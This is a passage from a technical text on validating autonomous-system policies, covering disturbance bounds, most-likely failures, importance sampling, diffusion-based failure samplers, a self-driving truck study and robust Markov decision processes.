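So the tester has to set a bound on the errors, and the result depends on that bound. In the earlier example, the true altitude difference is 40 metres and the simple policy's threshold is 50. If errors can reach 9 metres, the adversary can't prevent the advisory, but if they can reach 11 metres, it can prevent it at every step. Two testers who set different bounds could therefore report opposite results for the same policy in the same situation. The bound also matters when designers train a policy against an adversary. *Reward-Preserving Attacks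 For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an attack can make the task unsolvable if it is too strong and produces little robustness if it is too weak.

A tester can repeat the search at several bounds to avoid relying on one number. Mohan and colleagues' software does this by running each attack at a series of strengths and measuring the area under the resulting curve. The curve is more informative than the area, because a policy that fails suddenly at a certain error can have the same area as one that gets worse gradually.

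### A hundred unremarkable errors

A reasonable limit on the error at each step can still allow a very improbable trajectory. Suppose the altimeter's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ = 6 metres, and the tester limits each error to 2σ, or 12 metres. Errors at least this large occur about once in 22 readings, so the limit is not extreme. The true separation is 40 metres throughout, and the adversary adds 12 metres to each of 100 consecutive readings. The instrument shows 52 metres every time, and the simple policy never issues an advisory.

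An error of x lowers the log-density by x²/(2σ²) compared with an error of zero. An error of 2σ lowers it by 2 *nats*, the unit of natural logarithms, and 100 steps with that error lower it by 200. The error-free trajectory's density is therefore about 7 × 10⁸⁶ times that of this trajectory. The error-free trajectory isn't typical either, since random errors over 100 steps lower the log-density by about 50 nats on average. But that total is rarely more than 15 or 20 nats from its average, so 200 is still far outside the usual range. The average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/10, so an average error of 2σ is twenty standard deviations from zero.

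A floor on the likelihood of the whole trajectory, as in the constrained search described earlier, rules this out. It gives the adversary a budget to spend on any steps it likes. Here is how a budget of 50 nats compares with a limit of 2σ per step:

| Errors over 100 steps | Drop in log-density | Within 2σ at every step? | Within 50 nats in total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ once, otherwise zero | 2 | Yes | Yes |
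| σ at every step, same direction | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 2σ at every step, same direction | 200 | Yes | No |
| 10σ once, otherwise zero | 50 | No | Yes |

The budget allows a single error of 60 metres, which the per-step limit forbids. A tester who considers both extremes implausible can apply both limits.

Both limits still allow an error of σ in the same direction at each of the 100 steps. This sequence has the same density as one with errors of size σ and random signs, so the budget can't exclude one without excluding the other. But its average error is σ, which is ten times the standard deviation of a 100-step average. Excluding it would require a third limit, on the average error.

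The figure of 200 nats also depends on the errors being independent. If the altimeter instead has a constant offset, drawn once with the same standard deviation, a single draw can make the reading 12 metres too high at all 100 steps. The log-density then falls by 2 nats instead of 200, and the silent policy becomes a serious concern. The per-step limit covers both cases, so it is the safer choice when the tester has good evidence about the size of individual errors but little about how they depend on one another.

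### Where a bound can come from

A bound isn't arbitrary if it comes from a specification. Suppose the altimeter's manufacturer guarantees errors of at most 9 metres. An exhaustive search that finds no failures within that limit supports the claim that, in the situations it covers, the policy issues its advisories as long as the altimeter meets its specification. Another team can separately measure whether altimeters do meet it.

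When the search models an attacker, the natural limit is what that attacker can do. Wang and colleagues use this argument against a rival attack on KataGo that adds two moves to the board. They say that anyone able to force moves on an opponent could make the opponent resign. A similar objection applies to the Pong result. A change of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so an attacker would have to alter the data after the camera had recorded it. Someone with that much access could probably replace the whole image. The experiment is good evidence that the policy is fragile, but it doesn't describe a likely attack. The printed patches are more realistic, since the attacker only has to put an object where the robot's camera will see it.

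The attacker's resources can also set a bound. Tseng and colleagues consider a program more robust if training a successful adversary takes more computation. Training the adversary with the 81 per cent win rate took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train its victim, so an attacker could beat the program without having the resources to build a program like it.

But an attacker has no reason to stay within the tester's bound. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, points out that an attacker needs only one undefended route. A proof that covers small changes to an image doesn't cover a patch added to it, and a proof about one set of prompts to a language model wouldn't cover other prompts.

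When disturbances are natural, there is no attacker whose abilities could set the limit on the search. A tester who caps wind gusts at some speed has usually chosen that speed because stronger gusts are rare enough to accept. The search itself ignores probability, but the tester has already used probability to decide what to search.

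## Does the most likely failure represent the risk?

A likelihood-weighted search includes probability in its ranking, so it needs no cap to exclude far-fetched disturbances. But a search for the most likely failure returns only one trajectory. *Policy Validation* advises the tester to play back that trajectory and judge whether it merits concern, and says the tester can be more confident that the policy is safe if the trajectory is extremely implausible. That inference is sound only if the most likely failure accounts for much of the failure probability, or at least resembles the failures that do.

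### Seven ways to crash

In the system with three safety margins, seven trajectories end in a crash within three steps:

| Trajectory | Probability | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → crash | 0.01 | 21.4% |
| 2 → 2 → crash | 0.009 | 19.3% |
| 2 → 1 → crash | 0.009 | 19.3% |
| 2 → 2 → 2 → crash | 0.0081 | 17.4% |
| 2 → 2 → 1 → crash | 0.0081 | 17.4% |
| 2 → 1 → 1 → crash | 0.0018 | 3.9% |
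| 2 → 1 → 2 → crash | 0.00063 | 1.4% |
| All seven | 0.04663 | 100% |

The most likely crash has a probability of 1 per cent, but the system crashes in 4.7 per cent of runs. The most likely crash also happens on the first step, where only 21 per cent of crashes occur, compared with 39 per cent on the second step and 40 per cent on the third. Every extra step multiplies a trajectory's probability by a number below 1, so a search for the most likely trajectory favours short ones, even when the longer ones are numerous enough to be more likely in total.

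This gap widens as the time limit increases. Over 40 steps, the system has about a 54 per cent chance of crashing, but the most likely crash is still the immediate one, which has a 1 per cent chance.

An engineer may care more about how much of the risk shares a cause with the most likely crash. Four of the seven crashes end with a sudden drop from margin 2, with a combined probability of 0.02773, or 59 per cent of the total. Repairing that transition would therefore help far more than one would expect from the figure of 21 per cent. The other three crashes come from margin 1 and cannot be inferred from the most likely crash.

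### Ten thousand small failures

The most likely failure can account for only a small part of the total failure probability. Suppose a policy has one failing trajectory with probability 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 others with probability 10⁻⁷ each. The total is 0.00101, and the most likely failure contributes about 1 per cent of it. Eliminating that failure would only reduce the total to 0.001.

Comparing policies by their most likely failures can reverse their ranking. Suppose one policy's most likely failure has probability 10⁻⁵, but its total probability of failure is about 10⁻³. A second policy whose only failure has probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ looks twice as bad by this measure, although the first fails about 50 times as often.

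An exact search for the most likely failure puts limits on the total failure probability. If that failure has probability p and there are N failing trajectories, the total lies between p and Np. In this example the limits are 10⁻⁵ and 0.1, a factor of 10,000 apart. In the 40-second encounter with three options per second, N could be as large as 10¹⁹, so p would have to be below about 10⁻²² for the upper limit to guarantee a failure probability under 1 in 1,000.

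Tiny probabilities are also normal for long trajectories. If the three options were equally likely, every trajectory in that encounter, including the safe ones, would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. So a tester should judge whether a failure is implausible by comparing its likelihood with that of an ordinary safe run of the same length.

### What it takes to refute a bound

The same problem arises in probabilistic model checking. A requirement might be that the probability of a crash within three steps is at most 3 per cent. The most probable path to a bad state, which Han and colleagues call the *strongest evidence*, often has a probability far below such a bound and so does not by itself show that the system violates the requirement. They define a *counterexample* as a set of paths to bad states whose probabilities add up to more than the bound.

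In the three-margin system, the strongest evidence has probability 0.01. The three most probable crashes total 0.028, which is within the bound, and a fourth raises the total to 0.0361, so a counterexample needs at least four paths. Han and colleagues find such sets with algorithms for the *k shortest paths*, which list paths in order of decreasing probability until the total exceeds the bound. The resulting set has the fewest possible paths and, among sets of that size, the highest total probability. For the policy with 10,001 failures, refuting a bound of 5 in 10,000 takes 4,902 paths.

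Real models can need far more paths. Han and colleagues studied a protocol that lets computers in a ring elect a leader, and found that the size of a counterexample can grow doubly exponentially with settings such as the number of computers. *Representing PCTL counterexamples* (Damman, 2008) proposes merging states that behave alike and describing families of paths with regular expressions, which are patterns that can include repetition. The pattern "stay at margin 2 any number of times, then crash" covers three of the seven crashes above, with a total probability of 0.0271, and would cover 40 crashes in a 40-step version. An engineer can read a pattern like this, and it accounts for more of the risk than any single path.

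A model checker first calculates the total probability of failure from the model. If that probability exceeds the bound, it then searches for paths that explain the violation. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, point out that this search needs dedicated algorithms, because ordinary model checking doesn't produce the paths. A tester with a black-box simulator has a failure path but doesn't know the total probability of failure.

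### The densest failure

When disturbances are continuous, each exact trajectory has probability zero, and the "most likely" failure is the one with the highest density. Changing units can alter which failure this is when runs differ in length. Changing the scale in a less uniform way can alter it even when they don't. Take a pilot whose response delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds, and a manoeuvre that goes wrong if the pilot responds within half a second or between 10 and 12 seconds:

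| | Response within 0.5 s | Response after 10–12 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density, delay in seconds | **0.200** | 0.027 |
| Highest density, natural logarithm of delay | 0.090 | **0.271** |
| Probability | 9.5% | 4.5% |

For the same pilot, the most likely failure depends on how the tester records the delay. It is an instant response if the tester records the delay in seconds, but a delay of 10 seconds if the tester records its logarithm, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. The probabilities in the last row are the same on either scale.

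When the noise sequence is long, the most likely failure can also be unlike nearly all the others. Suppose a run has 100 independent sensor errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy fails when their average reaches 0.4. The failure with the highest probability density has an error of exactly 0.4 at every step. A typical failure has an average just above 0.4 with ordinary noise around it, and that noise lowers the log-density by about another 50 nats. Its density is therefore only about 10⁻²² times that of the constant-error failure, but noisy failures fill a vastly larger volume of the space of possible error sequences, so they make up practically all the failure probability.

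The smooth version is still useful because it isolates the persistent error in one direction that the noisy versions share. But it is a poor example of a typical failure. A tester judging plausibility by eye might dismiss a perfectly constant error as artificial. An engineer could add a filter that rejects constant readings, which would remove the failure with the highest probability density without reducing the risk.

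### When one path is enough

The densest failure can point to the wrong cause altogether. Suppose the same system also fails if any single error reaches 4.5. The nearest slow drift lies 4 units from the error-free run (100 errors of 0.4 have a combined length of 4), and the nearest spike lies 4.5 units away. The densest failure is therefore a drift. But a spike can occur at any of 100 steps:

| | Drift | A spike at any step | Drift's share |
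|---|---|---|---|
| Original noise | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9% |
| Half the noise | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 98% |

With the original noise, spikes cause more than ten times as many failures as drifts. Better sensors make both kinds of failure much rarer, but spike failures decline faster. With half the noise, drifts cause almost all the remaining failures.

*Large deviations theory* explains the reversal. If the noise shrinks while the system stays the same, the probability of each kind of failure falls roughly as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the nearest failure of that kind and σ is the size of the noise. Once σ is small enough, the nearest kind of failure is far more likely than any fixed number of more distant kinds combined. The most likely failure then does represent the risk, in the sense that nearly all failures look like it plus some noise.

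However, two kinds of failure at the same distance both remain important no matter how small the noise becomes. The formula also describes how fast the probability declines, and it can be a poor estimate of the probability itself. For the drift, it gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the true value. In practice, a tester can't tell whether the noise is small enough without knowing how far away the other kinds of failure are, and a search for the most likely failure doesn't look for them.

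### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate the total. The failure-rich distribution it draws from, Q, is called the *proposal*. The failure probability is the sum of P(τ) over all failing trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(τ) turns it into an average over draws from Q:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[τᵢ fails] · P(τᵢ)/Q(τᵢ)

Each failing run counts as its weight, P/Q, and each safe run counts as zero. If the proposal Q makes a particular crash 20 times as likely as the nominal model P does, each occurrence counts as a twentieth of a crash. The estimate is right on average provided that Q can produce every failure that P can.

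*Policy Validation* applies this to the aircraft problem by changing only the starting altitudes and vertical rates to make difficult starts more common. The proposal produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from direct sampling, and the estimate came close to the true value within 10,000 runs. Changing the transitions as well would have produced more collisions.

The ideal proposal for estimating a failure probability is the failure distribution itself. Every sampled run then fails and has a weight equal to the failure probability, so the estimate has no random error. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) shows how to sample from this distribution one step at a time, by multiplying the nominal probability of each move by v(next state)/v(current state), where v(s) is the probability of eventually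 failing from state s.

In the three-margin system, v is 0.04663 at the start. With two steps left, it is 0.028 at margin 2 and 0.127 at margin 1. On its first step, the sampler therefore stays at margin 2 with probability 0.90 × 0.028/0.04663, or 54 per cent. It has a 25 per cent chance of slipping to margin 1 and a 21 per cent chance of crashing. If it chooses later steps the same way, every run ends in a crash, and the seven crashes appear in exactly the shares listed in the first table.

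Of course, a tester who knows v at the start already has the answer. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer approximated v for a simulated car turning left across traffic by treating each other vehicle separately and training a neural network to combine the results. With four other vehicles, they got:

| How the disturbances were drawn | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of disturbances in collisions |
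|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 3.3% | −7.37 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| Approximate failure probabilities | 22% | −0.95 |

The nominal model produces collisions very slowly, but they are true samples from the failure distribution, so −0.44 is the value to match. Making all disturbances equally likely produces more collisions, but ones that would hardly ever happen. The approximate method produces 200 times as many collisions as the nominal model, and their likelihood is fairly close to that of the nominal model's collisions.

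To keep the calculation manageable, the proposal distribution allows only one of the other vehicles to deviate at each step. It can't produce a collision that requires two of them to deviate at the same step, so an importance-sampling estimate based on it would leave such collisions out.

### A proposal built around one failure

When the most likely failure is known, centring the proposal on it often works very well. But Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that proposals chosen by large deviations theory can perform badly. In some of their examples, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator as the event becomes rarer.

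A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose an instrument error z follows a standard normal distribution, and the policy fails if z is at least 4 or at most −4.2. The most likely failure is z = 4, so the tester draws 10,000 errors from a normal distribution centred there. About half of them cause a failure. The estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an apparent relative standard error of 2 per cent, but the true failure probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

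The missing 30 per cent lies on the other side. The chance that even one of the 10,000 draws lands there is about one in a trillion, and any draw that did would have a weight of at least 59 billion. The estimate is therefore right on average only because of an event that will almost certainly not occur. Its true variance is about 80 billion times that of plain simulation, but the standard error calculated from the sample does not reflect this.

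*Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) addresses this problem by mixing several proposals, and proves that certain mixtures are asymptotically optimal. In this example, the tester could draw half of the errors around 4 and half around −4.2, and no failing run would have a weight above 0.0007. But the tester has to know about both kinds of failure to build the mixture, and finding every kind can take an enormous amount of computation when there are many dimensions. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) acknowledges that good proposals are hard to construct in practice and analyses how the estimates behave when the proposal isn't optimal.

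### Approaching failure in stages

*Subset simulation* doesn't require the tester to name a failure in advance. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The tester might simulate 1,000 runs from the nominal model and keep the 100 that came closest to a collision. The tester then makes small random changes to these to produce a new batch of 1,000. A rule for accepting changes keeps the new runs distributed as they would be under the nominal model, given that they come at least as close to a collision as the furthest of the 100. The tester keeps the closest 100 of the new batch and repeats the process. If the tester selects the closest 100 four times and 40 per cent of the next batch collide, the estimated collision probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.4, or 4 × 10⁻⁵. This takes about 5,000 runs, and the same number of plain simulations would produce 0.2 collisions on average.

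The method relies on near misses leading to the failures that matter. If a kind of failure looks harmless until the last moment, the method may discard all the runs leading to it at an early stage, and the estimate will then be too low.

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) also works through stages, but it uses a neural network to generate the new runs. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise a little at a time, turning random numbers into samples that resemble its training data. DiFS samples disturbance sequences from the nominal model, simulates them, and trains the diffusion model on those that came closest to failure. The diffusion model then generates new sequences, DiFS trains it on the least safe of these, and the process repeats until the sequences cause failures. Because the diffusion model learns a distribution, it can represent several kinds of failure at once.

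Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked how faithfully this kind of sampler reproduces the real failures. Their simulated car crosses an intersection with noisy readings of another car's position and velocity. They spent three weeks running 771 million plain simulations, which produced 1,892 collisions with the other car coming from the north and between 1,017 and 1,083 for each of the other three directions. *Coverage* measures how much of the variety in those collisions a sampler captures, from 0 to 1:

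| Other car comes from | Plain collision rate | Diffusion: collision rate | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: collision rate | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0.80 | 0% | – |
| North | 0.0757% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 1.30% | 0.48 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.69% | 0.24 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.60% | 0.78 | 1.38% | 0.38 |

The diffusion model covers more of the variety of failures than the cross-entropy method in every case. The cross-entropy method fits a single bell-shaped distribution, which can't describe scattered failures, and it found no failures in the south scenario. But the diffusion model's results vary a lot. It misses more than half the variety in the west scenario, and its collision rate there doesn't show this.

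A sampler can raise its collision rate by leaving out some kinds of failure. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, compressed the 1,000 denoising steps of each model into one. In the north scenario, the collision rate rose from 0.48 to 2.32 per cent while coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The rate also rose and coverage fell in the other three scenarios, though less sharply. They had also tried to train one model for all four directions, but collisions from the north are so much more common that they dominated the training data and the model failed to capture the rest.

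These checks matter because the training procedure doesn't guarantee the right proportions. In the published algorithm, the model trains on its own earlier output without reweighting it by nominal probability, so errors in the proportions could build up from one round to the next. The checks can still miss rare kinds of failure, since one that makes up 1 in 10,000 collisions would probably be missing from a reference set of 1,000. A tester with a very safe system can't collect a reference set at all.

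### A commercial truck

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to compare AST and DiFS on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. Most earlier tests had used simple academic driver models. One such model collided in 40 per cent of plain simulations, while the commercial planner didn't collide in any.

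In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance. Warner and colleagues didn't measure real sensors. They treat this distribution as an upper limit that a sensor specification might set, so the likelihoods don't describe any particular truck on the road. After 1,000 training runs for each search method, they found:

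| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

Only the plain simulations directly estimate how often the truck would collide. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below about 0.15 per cent under this noise model. The rates of 94.6 and 3.1 per cent measure how good the two samplers are at causing collisions. DiFS could in principle serve as a proposal for importance sampling, but the tester would then need the probability of each sequence under the diffusion model, which is hard to compute because many chains of denoising steps can lead to the same sequence.

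AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, yet the collisions DiFS found were on average far more likely than AST's. The errors AST chose also suggest that it hadn't found the most likely failure. The truck collides when the errors shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but AST first shifted it to the right, which Warner and colleagues call unnecessary. Under a noise model centred on zero, an unnecessary shift lowers the likelihood, so the most likely failure wouldn't contain one.

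AST also suffered from *mode collapse*, meaning that all its collisions followed a similar pattern. But the pattern was reliable. The trained adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs when Warner and colleagues made the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter. An engineer could learn a good deal about this one weakness from AST's output, using a twentieth of the resources per collision, but could not learn how much of the risk it accounts for.

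The DiFS results were more varied, but included only nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s² to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues class these four as unavoidable and the other five as failures of the planner. But the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision on average, so an earlier response might have prevented some of the four. Another ten runs were near misses.

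Warner and colleagues point out that a plain simulation without a collision adds up log-probabilities over its full length, while an AST or DiFS collision ends the sum early. This makes their remark that DiFS finds failures about as likely as plain runs hard to interpret. If the distances in the noise model are in metres, an ordinary error at 50 metres adds about −1.9 at each step, so a run that stops 100 steps sooner scores about 190 higher for that reason alone. AST and DiFS collisions may also happen at different times. The gap of nearly 1,400 between their log-probabilities seems too large for timing alone to explain, but a fairer comparison would measure each collision against ordinary noise over the same number of steps.

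Before the main test, Warner and colleagues varied the fixed penalty that AST's adversary receives when a run ends safely:

| Penalty | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

In the pole-balancing test, a penalty of 10,000 was so large that its exact value hardly mattered. Here the log-probabilities run into the thousands, so an adversary with a penalty of 500 may well score better by choosing likely noise and letting the truck pass safely. The largest penalty produced the most collisions and the least likely ones, but neither the collision rate nor the likelihood of the collisions changes steadily with the penalty. Each setting has only one result, so some of the variation may be luck in training. Other settings mattered at least as much. For example, raising the learning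 rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the collision rate from 96 to 3 per cent.

### Tilting a learned model

A sampler can also shift probability toward failure gradually. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model on environments and the system's behaviour in them, then multiply the model's probabilities by exp(βS), where the score S should be higher for runs that resemble failures. The resulting distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model of any distribution with at least the same average score. The weighted adversary finds the peak of a distribution of the same form, with 1/λ in place of β.

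If a crash scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, setting β = 3 raises the crash rate of the three-margin system from 4.7 to about 50 per cent. The seven crashes keep their relative probabilities because they all have the same score. A score that also increased with severity would change these proportions, and the tester would need importance weights to restore them.

Khandait and colleagues tilt environments and behaviour together because a failure may need both to be unusual. If 1 environment in 1,000 is dangerous and 1 run in 1,000 fails there, the failure probability is one in a million. A sampler that picks only dangerous environments but leaves the behaviour to chance still fails only once in 1,000 runs. Tilting both can produce failures more often, provided failures score higher than safe runs. On standard benchmarks and a new tractor-trailer problem, the method matched or outperformed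 existing methods at finding failures.

The learned model doesn't have to match the real system, and the computationally intensive simulator only supplies data for the score. This is sensible for falsification, since the tester can run each candidate on the real simulator and discard any that don't fail. Estimating a failure probability requires more of the learned model, because importance weights calculated from it recover its own failure probability, which may be very different from the one under the nominal model.

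## What if the outcome probabilities are wrong or someone chooses them?

The nominal model may not match the real environment, in which case every likelihood and failure probability computed from it is wrong too. Testers usually fit such a model to records of ordinary operation, which contain few extreme events. The model is therefore least tested in its tails, where most failures of a mature system lie.

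*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty (Meets Neurosymbolic AI)* (Jansen, 2024) gives an example in which a transition occurs in 13 of 20 observations, so the simplest estimate of its probability is 0.65. But if the intervals must hold for all the model's uncertain transitions at once with 99 per cent confidence, the interval for this one runs from 0.24 to 1. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval of plus or minus one in a million would take more than three trillion observations. Methods designed for rare events need far fewer, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event has a probability below one in a million still takes about three million observations without the event.

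Jansen also points out that simple counting assigns a probability of zero to any transition that never occurred in the data. A likelihood-weighted search then never uses that transition, even if it is physically possible.

### Errors that persist

The altimeter's constant offset doesn't have to be large to make a persistent misreading a serious concern. Suppose the altimeter's error has a standard deviation of 6 metres, made up of fresh noise at every reading (5.7 metres) and an offset that stays the same for the whole flight (1.9 metres). Any two readings from one flight then have a correlation of only 0.1. A tester who models the readings as independent gets the distribution of each single reading exactly right and the behaviour of 100 readings badly wrong:

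| Over 100 readings | Independent errors | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average error | 0.6 m | 2.0 m |
| Chance that the average reaches 6 m | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 800 |
| Drop in log-density for an error of 6 m every time | 50 nats | 4.6 nats |

Under the independent model, the penalty for the persistent error is about eleven times too large, so the adversary will tend to search for other failures. A generous noise specification, like the upper limit in the truck study, gives only partial protection. The tester would have to make independent noise 3.3 times as wide to match the effect of this offset over 100 readings, and wider still for longer runs.

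More readings from the same flight don't help much, because they all share one draw of the offset. The tester needs many flights and has to compare their averages.

### Changing the aircraft

A direct way to look for such problems is to keep the policy fixed and change the model. *Policy Validation* does this for collision avoidance. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray optimised a policy for aircraft with a vertical acceleration limit of 1 m/s², then calculated its collision probability with other limits. With a limit of 0.25 m/s², the policy performed poorly from some starting states because the aircraft took longer to reach its target vertical rate. With 1.25 m/s², it was slightly safer than with the original limit.

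The two changes have such unequal effects because lowering the limit slows the climb much more than raising it speeds the climb up. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an order to climb at 5 metres per second. It gains 50 metres of altitude in 12.5 seconds at the original limit, 12 seconds at the higher one and 20 seconds at the lower one. A policy that gives the order 15 seconds before the aircraft meet would leave enough time at the original and higher limits, but not at the lower one.

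A search for likely failures under the original model could easily miss a failure caused by a sluggish climb. If that model always gives the aircraft its full acceleration, a sluggish climb is impossible. If the model includes random variation, a sluggish climb requires an improbable deviation at every step, although in reality a single factor, such as a heavy aircraft, could cause them all.

Kochenderfer and his co-authors recommend optimising the policy with a fairly simple model and evaluating it with as complex a model as the tester can justify. They say the tester can have more confidence in the policy if it still performs well under plausible changes to the model. But their example changes only one number. Ten uncertain numbers with five possible values each would give nearly ten million models to try, so it makes sense to search for the worst one.

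### An adversary that sets the odds

The adversary can search over models by choosing transition probabilities instead of outcomes. It picks them from an *uncertainty set*, which contains all the probabilities the tester considers possible, and chance then determines the next state. This problem is called a *robust MDP*. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) motivated this approach by noting that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate inaccurately. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of probability distributions to each state-action pair.

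Both papers deal with designing policies. For a policy that is already fixed, the worst expected return satisfies

V(s) = min over p in U(s) of Σ p(s′) [ R(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′) ]

where U(s) is the set of possible next-state distributions when the policy acts in state s, and γ is the discount factor. As with the equation for false observations, the tester can solve this one by applying it repeatedly, and each pass shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ.

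*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also calls this problem an adversarial MDP, but its adversary is usually weaker than the textbook's. It can make a crash more probable but can't guarantee one. If U(s) contains every distribution over the possible next states, the adversary can make any of those states certain, and the problem is the same as the textbook's with λ = 0.

The minimisation inside the equation is easy when the tester gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. The adversary first assigns every next state its lower limit. It then gives the remaining probability to the worst next state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second worst, and so on.

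### Summer and winter

The equation lets the adversary choose the probabilities in each state without regard to its choices elsewhere. This property is called *rectangularity*, because the set of allowed models is then a product of separate sets, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. (Researchers distinguish sets that are separate for each state from sets that are separate for each state and action. For a fixed policy with one action per state, the distinction makes no difference.)

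Suppose the tester of the three-margin system has two candidate models, one fitted to summer records and one to winter records. Sudden drops from margin 2 are more common in summer, and crashes from margin 1 are more common in winter. The chance of moving to or staying at margin 1 is the same in both, and the chance of moving to or staying at margin 2 makes up the rest:

| Model | Crash from margin 2 | Crash from margin 1 | Crash within three steps |
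|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.7% |
| Summer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 6.4% |
| Winter | 0.005 | 0.20 | 5.2% |
| Rectangular adversary | 0.02 | 0.20 | 9.2% |

The rectangular adversary uses the summer probabilities at margin 2 and the winter probabilities at margin 1. Its 9.2 per cent is a valid upper limit, but the system doesn't crash that often in either season. The textbook's formula for robust dynamic programming can also give a limit that no single model reaches, because it starts from a list of complete models but picks the worst one separately in each state.

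Whether 9.2 per cent is too pessimistic depends on what the uncertainty represents. Jansen distinguishes *static* uncertainty, where the model is chosen once, at the start, from *dynamic* uncertainty, where it can be chosen again at every step. The season doesn't change during a three-step run, so uncertainty about it is static. If the two models instead described gusty and calm air, which can alternate within seconds, the rectangular answer would be a reasonable worst case.

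With a short list of static models, the tester can evaluate the policy under each one and report the worst result, here 6.4 per cent. Grand-Clément shows that when the set contains infinitely many models and links the probabilities in different states, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst return falls below a given value can be NP-hard.

The proof uses the old puzzle of whether a network of one-way links has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The system moves along the links and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The adversary sets the probabilities on the links to keep the system away from the start for as long as possible. Its choices at different nodes are connected because the probabilities on the links into each node, like those on the links out, must add up to 1. With n nodes, the average time to get back to the start can't exceed n steps,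 and the worst return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the round trip exists. A fast method for evaluating any policy over any such set would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

Jansen's summary of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, makes the same division between convex rectangular sets, for which evaluation takes polynomial time, and non-rectangular sets, for which it is NP-hard. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) goes further and concludes that only sets that are separate for each state are tractable in general without extra assumptions, such as limits on the form of the rewards. The realistic alternative is too hard to compute, so testers often accept some pessimism.

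One compromise is to limit how often the adversary can depart from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes it under the name "lightning does not strike twice". The tester adds the number of past departures to the state and solves the problem as usual. If the adversary can replace the nominal probabilities with the worst ones only once in the three-step run, the crash probability is 7.2 per cent. The adversary's best plan is to wait until the system slips to margin 1, or until the last step if that doesn't happen. In policy design, this model has the drawback that the policy needs a record of past departures to respond well. A fixed policy doesn't adapt to them, so the drawback doesn't apply here.

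### Faster evaluation

Several papers from 2026 study how efficiently a computer can carry out robust evaluation. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) analyses *robust Markov chains*, which are robust MDPs with a fixed policy. It proves strongly polynomial bounds for two common kinds of uncertainty set, one limiting the largest change in any probability and the other limiting the sum of the changes. These bounds on the number of arithmetic operations don't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. For some other ways of measuring the change, the paper proves hardness results.

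*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) computes the robust value of a fixed policy with a single linear program when linear inequalities define the set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses policy iteration, which starts with a choice of probabilities for the adversary and repeatedly improves it.

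These methods work through a list of states, which a tester of real flight or driving software rarely has. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) suits that situation better because it estimates the adversary's values from samples. But those samples must come from the alternative models, so the tester has to build a simulator for each kind of error the adversary may exploit.

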